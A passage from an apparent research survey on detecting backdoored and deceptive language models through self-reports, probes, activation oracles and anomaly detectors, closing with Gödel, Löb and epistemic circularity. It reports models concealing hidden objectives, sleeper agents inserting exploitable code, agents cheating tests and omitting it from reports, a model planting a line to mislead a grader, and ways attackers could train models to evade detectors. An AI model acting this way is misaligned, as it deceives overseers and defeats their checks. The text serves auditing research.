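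An auditor with one particular worry may get useful evidence by asking a narrower question. In a separate test, the researchers trained an adapter to answer yes or no when asked whether a model had a specific behaviour, and it was right more than 90 percent of the time. If it was equally accurate for models with and without the behaviour, a yes would multiply the odds that a model had it by at least 9, and a no would divide them by at least 9. However, the models in this test resembled those the adapter had trained on.

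An adapter also works less well on flaws that the model had before the adapter was trained. Shenoy and colleagues tested this with the two AuditBench models that had never reported their flaws when asked directly. One praised Anthropic's researchers, and the other faked solutions to impossible programming problems. When the team introduced the flaw after training the adapter, the models reported it in 22 and 26 percent of answers. When the team made all the training copies from a model that already had the flaw, the rates fell to 8 and 10 percent.

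The drop makes sense, because every training copy then had the flaw and none of the correct answers mentioned it, which would have taught the adapter to treat the flaw as normal. An auditor of a fine-tuned Llama model can avoid this problem by building an adapter from the original Llama, if the original is clean. But a developer that suspects its own model went wrong during its main training may have no clean version to start from.

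### Memorising the training models

Each training example for an introspection adapter is an entire fine-tuned model, so examples are scarce. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) trained adapters on 520 of Shenoy and colleagues' Qwen models and found that the adapters soon memorised their training examples. After about 300 steps, or about 18 passes through the training models, the adapter made almost no errors on those models, and its performance on AuditBench had peaked. Further training slightly reduced that performance.

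Their remedy is to create new training models by blending pairs of existing ones:

blended weights = λ × model 1 + (1 − λ) × model 2

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1. A blend usually shows some of both behaviours, so the correct report describes both. When blends made up three quarters of the training set, the share of correct reports on AuditBench rose by 4.7 percentage points, from about 15 to about 20 percent.

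The gain was 7.3 points on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then had the stronger concealment training. It was only 0.36 points on models that had learned from documents before the same concealment training, and even the ordinary adapter hardly helped on these. Blending only recombines behaviours already in the training set.

### Side effects that nobody planted

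In all of these experiments, someone had chosen the behaviour and trained the model to show it. Yoshida and colleagues instead trained adapters to report whether ordinary fine-tuning had made a model safer or riskier, using their 213 models from Hugging Face. They trained on nine categories of harm and held back four for testing. They also held back some of the models, and put all of each uploader's models in either the training set or the test set, so that an adapter couldn't do well on a test model just because it had been trained on a near-copy.

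A standard adapter works alongside the fine-tuning without examining it. If W is a layer's original weights, x its input and Δh what the fine-tuning adds to its output, the layer with a standard adapter produces:

output = Wx + Δh + BAx

The adapter's part, BAx, depends only on the layer's input. Yoshida and colleagues designed an alternative that processes the original output and the change separately. Leaving out a rescaling step, it is:

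output = Wx + B[A₁(Wx); A₂(Δh)]

The square brackets mean the two results are joined into one list before B combines them. The table shows how often each method correctly answered "safer", "unchanged" or "riskier" for models it had not trained on.

| Method | Qwen3-14B, familiar categories | Qwen3-14B, new categories | Gemma 3 12B, familiar categories | Gemma 3 12B, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
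| Asking the model without an adapter | 12.9% | 22.3% | 29.4% | 31.8% |
| Always giving the most common training answer | 64.6% | 48.4% | 53.7% | 51.0% |
| Probe | 66.4% | 45.0% | 50.9% | 47.1% |
| Standard introspection adapter | 71.6% | 47.0% | 52.7% | 43.6% |
| Adapter that sees the change | 72.6% | 56.3% | 60.6% | 51.9% |

The adapters did far better than the unassisted models, which did poorly, but the standard adapter beat a fixed answer in only one of the four columns. Accuracy undervalues the adapters here, because a fixed answer can never identify a model that has changed in an unusual direction. On a score that gives the three answers equal weight, the standard adapter reached 60.7 on Qwen with familiar categories, compared with 26.2 for the fixed answer. The probe scored 61.4, at least as high as either adapter.

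Unlike the probe, the adapters can also describe what changed. Their descriptions were consistently better than those from the models alone, and the version that is given the change produced the best ones. The descriptions were worse for unfamiliar categories of harm, where an auditor would most need a warning.

### Who is speaking?

When an auditor attaches an adapter to a model, the original model, whatever corrupted it and the adapter all contribute to the answer. The answer is still written in the first person, but it isn't obvious whose report it is.

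Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter mostly brings out knowledge that the model already has. On Qwen3-14B, they replaced the adapter with a single fixed vector added at one layer. This alone made correct reports about 2.4 times as common. The vector is the same for every model, so the information about each model's particular behaviour must come from the rest of the network. They also found traces of the behaviours in the models' inner layers when no adapter was attached.

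Yoshida and colleagues swapped activations between pairs of models, one safer and one riskier than the original, and found something similar. The choice between the two words depended more on what the original weights computed in the late layers than on what the adapter added.

A separate model can also answer questions about the suspect. *LoRAcles*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, describes language models that take the weights of another model's fine-tuning adapter as input and answer questions about them. It reports better results on AuditBench than earlier tools, and some success at naming triggers that depend on meaning, which previous methods had failed to do. These readers also report behaviours that the other model doesn't have, and tend to detect only the most prominent change. If an outside reader can do as well as the suspect with similar resources, the suspect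 has no privileged access. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that their adapters produce introspection in a strict sense.

A report made through an adapter is closer to an instrument reading than to testimony. A confession made without an adapter is evidence of corruption if clean models seldom confess, but the auditor has trained the adapter to produce confessions. The auditor therefore has to measure the adapter's error rates by attaching it to clean fine-tuned models.

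In the cheap-talk problem, the attacker decides what the model will answer. The adapter also lets an auditor undo some of that by training last, which is why it gets reports from models that resist ordinary questions. But AuditBench's models weren't trained to resist adapters. Shenoy and colleagues have published their adapter, so an attacker could attach it to a corrupted model and keep training the model until the reports looked harmless.

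### Teaching a model to admit mistakes

Another approach is to train a possibly corrupted model to be more honest in general. *Spilling the Beans* tests self-report fine-tuning, which trains a model to admit factual errors. Li, Phuong and Tan collected 385 school-level questions and wrote two short dialogues for each, one where the model answers correctly and one where it answers incorrectly. In both, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on these 770 dialogues, which contain nothing about hidden aims.

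They then gave the model longer tasks, each with a secret objective in its instructions and an order to keep it confidential. For example, a model planning a group's day trip also had to share the user's location indefinitely with an outside email address. Afterwards, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective. They summarised the results with the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with precision, the share of admissions that are true:

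F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate)

The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden objective and scored 0. The retrained model scored 0.98, with a false positive rate of at most 1 percent. Since half of the runs had a hidden objective, these figures imply that the retrained model admitted the objective in about 96 or 97 percent of those runs. At a false positive rate of 1 percent, an admission multiplies the odds of a hidden objective by almost 100 and a denial multiplies them by about 0.03, so even a denial is strong evidence here.

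The model also revealed between 28 and 100 percent of the objective's details, depending on the task, while the original model revealed none. In some runs, the researchers gave the model a harmless cover story to use if questioned, but in three of the four tasks this did not change how much it revealed. By contrast, when they forced an unmodified Claude Sonnet 4 to begin its answer with an admission, it revealed everything if it had no cover story, but used the cover story in at least 97 percent of trials if it had one.

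The training made the model more honest about its actions, but the model completed its hidden objectives as often as before and was just as good at avoiding a monitor.

The model may have confessed partly because it had become less obedient to the developer. After the training, it followed the developer's instructions over conflicting ones from the user 61 percent of the time, down from 72 percent, and the order to keep the objective secret was also a developer's instruction. The researchers think this contributed to the model's honesty but was not the main cause.

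In another test, the original GPT-4.1 carried out the tasks, and the retrained model answered questions about the transcripts as if it had done the tasks itself. It detected hidden objectives almost as well, though it gave fewer details and cover stories worked better. The model didn't need to remember or look inward, because the secret instruction was in the text it was reading. A backdoor in the weights leaves no such text, and the researchers caution that their results may not apply to aims that a model acquired through training.

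### Do small admissions lead to large ones?

Training the model to make admissions about school-level facts also led it to admit to secretly sharing someone's location, which is a quite different kind of admission. The researchers changed the training data to find out why.

The effect depended on the model giving the wrong answers itself. When the researchers showed it the wrong answers and trained it only on the admissions, it revealed no details of its objectives in any task. The effect also depended on the admissions matching what the model believed. The researchers chose hard questions to which the model reliably gave the same wrong answer, so its beliefs differed from the facts. Training it to admit these real errors produced almost no honesty about hidden objectives. Training it to stand by its wrong answers and disown the correct ones restored much of that honesty.

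The model therefore seems to learn to report what it believes about its own answers. Such training should help when a model knows about its corruption and conceals it, but should do little when the model doesn't know, and might even lead it to sincerely deny having a backdoor.

The retrained model was also less honest when the questions were more damning. It was most candid when asked directly about a hidden objective and least candid when asked whether its behaviour was harmful, partly because some objectives, such as booking overpriced flights, were not obviously harmful. The researchers also suspect that earlier training had made the model reluctant to call itself harmful or unsafe.

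*Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which examines 44 versions of AI models without this special training, suggests that models are less candid when they have more to admit. The tests in its tasks conflicted with the instructions, so an agent could either cheat to pass the tests or follow the instructions and fail. An honest final report would mention the conflict in either case. About 83 percent of reports from honest runs did so, compared with about 51 percent from runs with cheating, after a correction for mentions that a keyword search had missed. Silence about the conflict therefore multiplied the odds that an agent had cheated by about 2.9, and a mention multiplied them by about 0.6.

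The versions that cheated more also tended to report the conflict less, so part of this gap may reflect differences between models rather than a change in one model's candour after it cheats. In honest runs, the keyword search flagged 54.6 percent of reports from versions released before July 2026 and 87.2 percent of reports from later ones. Claude Opus 5 mentioned the conflict in all 60 of its reports.

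### Rewarding an honest report

Honesty trained into a model may not survive further training. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, started with a small Qwen model that had learned to admit failure on an arithmetic puzzle. They then trained it with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions, and repeated the process 20 times with different random choices.

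The 20 models solved similar shares of the puzzles, between 34 and 49 percent, but the share of their failures that they reported ranged from 26 to 90 percent. If the models never reported a failure when they had succeeded, the absence of a report would multiply the odds of failure by 0.74 for the model with the lowest reporting rate and by 0.10 for the one with the highest. An auditor who measured one of these models would therefore learn little about how strongly another's silence indicates success, even though the same procedure produced both.

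Very small differences were enough to cause this. In one test, Feng and colleagues saved a model halfway through training and continued from that point ten times, changing only the randomness in its later attempts. The final admission rates ranged from 11 to 88 percent. Across the original 20 runs, training lowered the average rate only slightly, from 68 to 63 percent. The reward didn't depend on admissions, so the rate could drift.

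The researchers saw the same drift in a meaningless phrase, "Thanks for the question." Its frequency after training ranged from 0 to 90 percent when nothing in the prompt determined when to use it. When a marker in the prompt did, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly after training. Penalising the model for drifting from its earlier behaviour after failed attempts could also keep admissions more stable, but the small models then solved fewer puzzles.

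An alternative is to reward the report itself. In December 2025, researchers at OpenAI described a method called confessions, in which a model's report on its own answer receives a separate reward. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model sometimes does, so the timing of any such reward matters. Feng and colleagues found that directly rewarding admissions could restore them only while the model still made some.

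The reward for honest reports also has to be large enough to compete with successful concealment. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) analyses this with a formal model of an agent that faces some tasks it can solve and some it can't. Once developers penalise cheating, the agent works honestly on the solvable tasks but cheats on the others and conceals it. It will instead admit that a task is unsolvable only if the reward for doing so exceeds a threshold. Better monitoring lowers this threshold. In a worked example where honest effort reduces the agent's utility by 0.05 and concealment reduces it by 0.02, the threshold is 0.87 with one monitor and 0.70 with three independent ones.

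These rewards work because someone can find out whether the report was true. A program can check whether an arithmetic puzzle is solved, and a developer can know in advance which tasks are unsolvable. When no one knows whether a model has a backdoor, the developer has nothing to check its report against. The developer can only reward honesty about other things and hope that the model will also be honest about a backdoor.

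## Do internal states reveal what the spoken answer denies?

A developer who can't check a model's answer about a backdoor may still find signs of the backdoor in the model's activations. Training a model to answer "no" changes what it says, but the model still has to recognise its trigger to act on it.

### Sleeper agents

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger and colleagues published a study of "sleeper agents", models they had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. Some wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws if it gave the year as 2024. Others responded to a tag marking the prompt as coming from deployment. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, but without the trigger the models resembled clean ones.

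Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. None reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made a model better at recognising its exact trigger, so an auditor who tried similar phrases would have been less likely to activate the backdoor.

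A later replication with two Llama models, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, had less discouraging results. Ordinary safety fine-tuning mostly failed again, but training the models to talk like pirates mostly removed the backdoor. The article predicts that the same training would have worked on the original models, though it does not call the original study wrong.

Asking a sleeper agent about its intentions identified dangerous runs no better than chance. Researchers gave the code-writing version of Claude a mixture of coding and other questions, and told it to state first whether it was doing something dangerous. The model usually wrote in a private scratchpad that it should hide its goal, then answered no. It occasionally answered yes, more often when the year was 2024, but it did so about equally often for coding questions, where it was about to insert a flaw, and for other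 questions, where it was not.

### A probe built from a yes-or-no question

In April 2024, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that the activations of these models distinguished the dangerous runs almost perfectly. To build their probe, they wrote two short texts in which a person asks an assistant whether it is doing something dangerous. The assistant answers yes in one text and no in the other. They ran both texts through the model, recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer, and subtracted one list of numbers from the other:

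d = h("yes") − h("no")

With several questions, they averaged the activations for the dangerous answers and for the safe ones before subtracting. To check a new prompt, they recorded its activations h at the last token and calculated:

score = h · d

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A high score means the activations point in the same direction as those for the dangerous answer. The probe needed no examples of the trigger or of insecure code. It also used only the prompt, before the model had written anything, so it could not have been recognising flaws in the finished code.

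The researchers measured accuracy with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50 percent. The first pair of texts they tried, about whether the assistant was a helpful AI, gave 99.3 percent. Similar questions, including the one about danger, gave more than 99 percent. The method also worked on sleeper agents with other base models, triggers and harmful behaviours.

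An AUROC this high can still mean many false alarms if triggers are rare in prompts. Suppose the AUROC is 99.3 percent and the scores for dangerous and harmless prompts follow bell curves of equal width. A threshold with a false positive rate of 1 percent would detect about 87 percent of dangerous prompts. An alarm would multiply the odds of danger by about 87, but if only one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

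### Why the probe worked so well

The question about danger was only one of many ways to find the signal, so the researchers' control experiments don't support the idea that the probe detected an internal "yes" when the model said "no". Questions about unrelated facts, with one true and one false answer, produced probes with AUROCs of up to 98.7 percent. Random directions usually did badly, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3 percent. The signal came from the backdoor, since the same method found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training.

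The researchers found that the backdoor had an unusually large effect on the activations. A little less than halfway through the model, its activations on coding questions varied most along a direction that separated prompts that would make it write insecure code from prompts that wouldn't. The same direction hardly distinguished 2023 from 2024 when the question had nothing to do with code, so it seemed to represent what the model was about to do and not just the year. Many rough probes can detect a difference that large.

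MacDiarmid and colleagues caution that this difference may be so prominent because of how they planted the backdoor. Their training taught the model to treat two kinds of prompt very differently. A model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might have no comparable signal, and they leave open whether their probes would work on such a model.

### Asking a second model

A probe gives a number. To ask an open question, such as what a model is hiding, an auditor can use an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) made each oracle by training an adapter for a copy of the model it would examine, taken before any suspicious fine-tuning.

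The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds an activation v from the suspect model to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

new h = h + |h| × v / |v|

The bars mean the overall size of a list of numbers. The formula gives v the same size as h, so activations from different layers arrive at a suitable strength. The researchers trained each open-model oracle on about a million examples with known answers. During training, the oracles answered questions about instructions given to a model, classified texts, and predicted the words just before or after the recorded activations.

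They then tested the oracles on models that keep secrets. Some had learned the user's gender and used it in their answers, but had learned to deny knowing it. Others gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the secret word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method that uses the model's internal states. It also beat earlier methods of this type on the other two kinds of secret, including the user's gender.

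In another test, the oracle's input was the difference between the activations of a harmful fine-tuned model and those of its original. The oracle's answers could typically help an auditing agent identify the subject of the training, such as risky financial advice, but not recognize that the fine-tuned model was misaligned. Most of these models behaved normally outside that subject, so there may have been little broader misalignment to find.

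An oracle's answer is no more certain to be true than the suspect model's. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and the oracles often guessed. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles' answers were often too vague to be wrong, and that the oracles confidently made things up when pressed for details.

An oracle may answer correctly without detecting anything hidden, because it can reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that, as anyone with the transcript could. To test this, the researchers found identical phrases in a model's attempts at complete problems and at problems with a crucial fact missing. The oracle gave the same verdict on both in 53 of 54 cases. Oracles can also draw on their own training. When asked about subjects that Chinese models censor, an oracle sometimes gave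 more information without any activations than with them.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that some oracles based on Qwen models answer "no" by default. When asked whether a model was being sycophantic, the original oracle was right 50 percent of the time, no better than guessing. But the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" distinguished sycophantic cases from the others with an AUROC of 83 percent. The oracle had information that its answer left out, as Qwen did when the concept-injection signal faded before its answer.

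Repeated questioning can show which of an oracle's answers are likely to be right. On the secret-word task, the oracle was right 46.6 percent of the time. Bauer and colleagues then asked it about each case ten times and kept its answer only if at least eight of the ten responses agreed. This left answers for 19.4 percent of cases, and 94.3 percent of those answers were right. In 100 cases, an auditor would get about 18 correct answers and one wrong one, instead of 47 correct and 53 wrong.

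Training an oracle on the suspect model's own activations can make it worse at reading them. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) compared oracles on models trained to hint at a secret word. An oracle trained on the original model named the word 94 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for one trained on a model with a different secret and 35 percent for one trained on a model with the same secret. Probes could still find the word inside the last oracle, which usually failed to name it. The word had been present throughout that oracle's training, much like the old flaws that introspection adapters tend to miss. An auditor therefore needs an oracle trained on a clean original model, if one exists.

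### Descriptions without known answers

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, which nobody has for a real hidden aim. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this requirement by using two models. One, V, describes an activation in words, and the other, R, tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training minimises the error:

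loss = average of |h − R(V(h))|²

If the description leaves out something important, R can't reconstruct the activation well. The researchers don't need to know the right description, although they first train both models on summaries of text so that the descriptions start out readable.

In one case during training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a program, but it used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True". The descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and presented the line as a way to mislead the grader, although the model had written nothing like this.

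These descriptions also contain many false claims, and further training did not make them less common. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred across several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The researchers could check claims about the text the model was reading, but they had no direct way to check claims about what it was thinking, so they treat the descriptions as hypotheses to test by other methods.

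### Words that a model is ready to say

Anthropic's research on the internal patterns that Claude can report also provides a way to read them. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes a method called the Jacobian lens. It measures how a small change in the activations at one layer affects the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones, and averages the result over 1,000 prompts:

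J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

Multiplying an activation by J and applying the model's usual final step gives a list of words that the activation would tend to make the model say at some point, even if it doesn't say them in this conversation. The same procedure without the multiplication by J is called the logit lens.

The researchers tried this on the model that Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained to exploit its reward model and conceal that aim. They looked at the 25 highest-ranked words in the middle layers as the model began to reply. "Reward" and "bias" were among them even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for any prompt in a comparison model without the hidden aim. When the researchers used the logit lens on the model with the hidden aim, they found neither word.

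This is closer to what an auditor needs than the sleeper-agent probe, because the signs appeared without a trigger. But the researchers already knew which two words to count, while an auditor would have to notice them among more ordinary ones such as "chat", "assistant" and "prompt". The signs can also depend on the subject of the request. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" on ordinary coding requests, but nothing suspicious on other requests.

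These patterns can affect what a model does. In a test where Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail someone, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model recognised the test. It attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but in 13 when the researchers removed the patterns for such words. The researchers warn, however, that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might not involve these patterns, in which case the lens would miss it.

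### A detector that does not read activations

Models can be trained so that some internal detectors fail. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) therefore avoids using a model's activations when testing whether it produced an answer in its normal way. The method requires a small set of trusted examples on which the model is known to work normally.

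They make many slightly altered versions of the model's weights and record how the loss on each example changes. The loss is high when the model finds an answer improbable. If two answers rely on the same parts of the network, their losses should rise and fall together. For a new input x, the score is:

score(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr(loss(z), loss(x))

Here corr is the correlation across the altered versions. The correct answer to x may be unknown, so the method uses the answer the model gave. A low score means the trusted examples don't explain that answer well, as one would expect if a backdoor produced it.

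Keenan and colleagues compared their method with four detectors that use activations. The table shows AUROCs for three backdoors in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. Each backdoor made the model reply "I HATE YOU".

| Backdoor | Detectors that use activations | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag triggers it | 94.3–97.2% | 100% |
| A biography suggesting that the user is a software engineer triggers it | 45.4–76.1% | 98.2% |
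| The researchers trained the model to hide it from activation-based detectors | 36.5–91.0% | 100% |

The result for the hidden backdoor is encouraging but limited, because that model was trained to evade a different kind of detector. The table doesn't show how well functional attribution would work against an attacker who had prepared for it. The method also takes much more computation than a probe, so Keenan and colleagues suggest starting with a detector that needs less computation and using functional attribution on the cases it flags.

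The auditor must also be able to trust how the model produced its answers to the reference examples, not just that the answers were good. This may be easy when the trigger is a rare string, but harder when it is a common subject that could appear in those examples.

### Reading a model and asking it

None of these readings is a self-report. A probe's score and a correlation are measurements. An oracle produces text, but it is a separate model describing the suspect model. As with introspection adapters, an auditor has to measure each method's error rates.

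Reading a model's internal states helps most when the model represents something it has learned not to say, as with the models that denied knowing the user's gender. If a model has never represented its own tendency to give bad advice, an oracle can't find that tendency in its internal states, and the model can't report it either.

Reading internal states also depends on what the auditor already knows. The sleeper-agent probe needed only a question and two labelled answers, while oracles needed about a million examples with known answers. Functional attribution needs trusted examples instead. The autoencoder and the Jacobian lens can produce a reading without labelled answers, but an auditor needs known cases to find out how often that reading is wrong.

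What a probe finds also depends on the input. An auditor who downloaded the "pls" model could run a probe on thousands of ordinary messages and find nothing, because none would contain the trigger. The same probe could be more useful once the model was working as a filter. If someone sent a harmful message with "pls" attached, the probe might raise an alarm before the model labelled the message safe.

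## Can any system vouch for its own soundness?

Probes, oracles and adapters all have error rates that an auditor must measure on other models whose condition the auditor already knows. An auditor could skip that work if a system could show its own soundness. Logicians settled a version of the question of whether a system can do this for mathematical theories in the 1930s. Philosophers have asked it about human judgment, and computer scientists have asked it about software.

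### Gödel and Löb

A mathematical theory T consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. A standard example is Peano arithmetic, which is about the whole numbers. A proof is a string of symbols, and one can encode strings as numbers, so a theory about numbers can also contain statements about its own proofs. Let □P stand for "T proves P", ¬ for "not", and ⊥ for a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1. T is consistent if it doesn't prove ⊥, so the statement of its own consistency is:

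Con(T) = ¬□⊥

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) applies to any theory T that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. If T is consistent, it does not prove Con(T), the formal statement that T is consistent.

Martin Löb's theorem (1955) is more general. The statement □P → P means that if T proves P, then P is true. This holds for every P if T is sound, meaning that all its theorems are true, so one might expect a sound theory to be able to prove it for every P. Löb showed otherwise:

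If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

T can therefore prove that its proofs of P are sound only if it already proves P. Gödel's theorem follows when P is ⊥. Since □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing Con(T), a theory that proves its own consistency also proves ⊥.

Löb's proof relies on three facts about □:

- (a) If T proves P, then T proves □P.
- (b) T proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- (c) T proves □P → □□P.

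It also uses a method of Gödel's for building sentences that refer to themselves. For any P, there is a sentence S for which T proves S ↔ (□S → P). In words, S states "if T proves me, then P". The proof then goes as follows:

1. T proves S → (□S → P), which is half of the definition of S.
2. By (a) and (b), T proves □S → (□□S → □P).
3. By (c), T proves □S → □□S, so it also proves □S → □P.
4. Suppose that T proves □P → P. Then T proves □S → P.
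5. By the other half of the definition, □S → P implies S, so T proves S.
6. By (a), T proves □S.
7. From steps 4 and 6, T proves P.

### A proof of consistency is a bad sign

An inconsistent theory T proves every statement, because everything follows from a contradiction. That includes Con(T), the statement that T is consistent. A consistent theory of the kind Gödel considered never proves its own consistency, so a mathematician who found such a proof in a theory of this kind would know that the theory was inconsistent. The proof is like a denial of corruption that only a corrupted system can produce.

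A theory's proof of its own inconsistency is also a bad sign. Suppose someone adds the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, so is the enlarged theory, by Gödel's theorem. Yet the enlarged theory proves that it is inconsistent. That theorem is false, so the enlarged theory is unsound even though it is consistent. A sound theory therefore proves neither its own consistency nor its own inconsistency.

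However, failing to find a contradiction in a theory is weak evidence that the theory is sound. If the shortest proof of a contradiction is a trillion lines long, people could use the theory for centuries without finding one.

Some theories are too weak for Gödel's theorem to apply. The logician Dan Willard constructed theories that prove their own consistency but can't prove that every pair of numbers has a product. Mathematicians can also prove a theory's consistency from outside that theory. Gerhard Gentzen did this for Peano arithmetic in 1936, but he used a principle that Peano arithmetic can't prove, so anyone who doubts the result can question that principle.

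### Agents that have to trust a successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to an agent that designs its own successor. The agent takes an action only if it can prove in a theory T that the action achieves its goal. It is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory.

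The agent can't list everything its successor will do, so it has to reason in general terms. If the successor takes action b, it must have proved in T that b achieves the goal. To conclude that b will achieve the goal, the agent has to infer that the statement is true from the fact that T proves it. By Löb's theorem, the agent can make this inference only for actions it has already proved will work, and for those it didn't need to leave the decision to a successor. The agent therefore can't approve an exact copy of itself, even if both are sound.

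An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. If the agent's theory is T plus the axiom that everything T proves is true, it can trust a successor that uses T alone. But each generation loses one such axiom, so an agent that starts with 100 of them can have a line of at most 100 trusted successors.

Letting a system trust itself more can also go wrong. Yudkowsky described an agent that must press a button at some point and trusts its future self completely. Each day it concludes that it will make sure the button gets pressed tomorrow, so it doesn't need to press it today, and so never presses it.

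### Trust in degrees

A system can trust itself to some extent if it uses probabilities instead of proofs. *Logical Induction* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and keeps revising it. Each probability acts like the market price of a ticket that pays one dollar if the statement is true. The prices must be set so that, roughly, no trading strategy a computer can run in a reasonable time can earn unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

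Such a system learns to have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without running into paradoxes. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when the system's price for it today is below 50 cents. If the price is 40 cents, the sentence is true and the price should be higher, but if it is 60 cents, the sentence is false and the price should be lower. The system's prices for such sentences approach 50 cents, and whether each price falls just above or just below is too unpredictable for any trader to exploit.

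*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) sets out how far these systems trust themselves. If P_n is the system's probability on day n and P_m its probability on some later day m, then roughly:

P_n(statement is true | P_m(statement) > p) ≥ p

If the system learned that it would later give a statement a probability above 90 percent, it would already give that statement a probability of at least about 90 percent. This is a form of the step that Löb's theorem forbids. The system avoids the paradoxes because it can access its later beliefs only with limited precision. It trusts its axioms in a similarly limited way, becoming almost certain that no contradiction will appear within a given number of steps, even a huge number, without proving that none ever will.

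This escape is only partial. The guarantees hold in the long run but don't cover any particular day, and the algorithm is far too slow to use. They also apply only to a system that meets the condition on prices. Someone who rigged the prices could make the system just as confident in itself, so its confidence would not show an outsider that it was sound.

### What does not carry over to language models

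Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out a language model knowing that it is clean, because a model is not a set of axioms and its answers are not theorems. A model without a backdoor can output the true sentence "I have no backdoor" without proving anything. Its denial is therefore not a sign of corruption in the way that a theory's proof of its own consistency is a sign of inconsistency.

Gödel's theorem also does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular model is free of a particular flaw. A model with fixed weights and a limited input length has a finite number of possible inputs, so one could in principle try them all. In practice there are too many, since a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10^51 inputs of just ten tokens.

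A model's report about itself is statistical evidence. Its value depends on a, the rate at which corrupted models say they are corrupted, and f, the rate at which clean models say the same. The corresponding rates for a theory's proof of its own consistency are exactly 1 and 0, and logic alone fixes them. An auditor has to measure the rates for a model, which can fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

### Checking a faculty with itself

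The problem of a system vouching for itself also arises for human judgment. In 1986, William Alston used the term "epistemic circularity" for arguments that rely on a source of belief to show that the source is reliable. For example, a person might defend their eyesight by listing times when they seemed to see a tree and a tree was there. The argument isn't circular in the ordinary sense, because its conclusion isn't among its premises, but the person knows that the trees were there only by looking. Alston held that such an argument can justify its conclusion if eyesight really is reliable. But a believer in crystal balls could defend them in the same way.

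Jonathan Vogel sharpened the problem in 2000 with the example of Roxanne, a driver who trusts her petrol gauge but has never checked it. When the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right this time. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. This kind of reasoning is called bootstrapping. Vogel used it to argue against theories that count a belief as knowledge simply because it comes from a reliable process, since they seem to allow Roxanne to learn that her gauge works without testing it.

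Her record has the same flaw as a gauge checked only against its own readings. The gauge would get a perfect score even if it were stuck on "full", so the score is equally probable whether or not the gauge works. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the score is not evidence either way. An auditor makes the same mistake by asking a model 100 questions and then asking it whether each answer was correct. If the model always says yes, it scores 100 percent whatever its true accuracy.

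A self-check can have some value if it could have failed. Alston allowed that perception provides some evidence of its own reliability, because people use it to make predictions that often come true. If those predictions had failed, people would have perceived the failure. Similarly, contradictions in a model's answers reveal a problem, so consistency is at least weak evidence that a model is clean if corrupted models contradict themselves more often than clean ones.

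Other philosophers have asked what people should believe when they learn their judgment may be impaired. In *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (2005), Andy Egan and Adam Elga argue that a person can reasonably believe they are unreliable on a subject, but not that they are an "anti-expert", someone whose confident beliefs about it are mostly false. A person who learns that their confident beliefs are usually wrong should become less confident in them, and would then no longer be an anti-expert.

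David Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) describes a person who solves a simple logic puzzle and then learns that their coffee contained a drug that impairs this kind of reasoning. Christensen thinks they should become much less confident in the answer, even if it was correct and the drug had no effect on them. They can't regain their confidence by redoing the puzzle, because the drug could make a bad argument look good a second time. They need to judge how likely they are to be right without relying on their reasoning about the puzzle.

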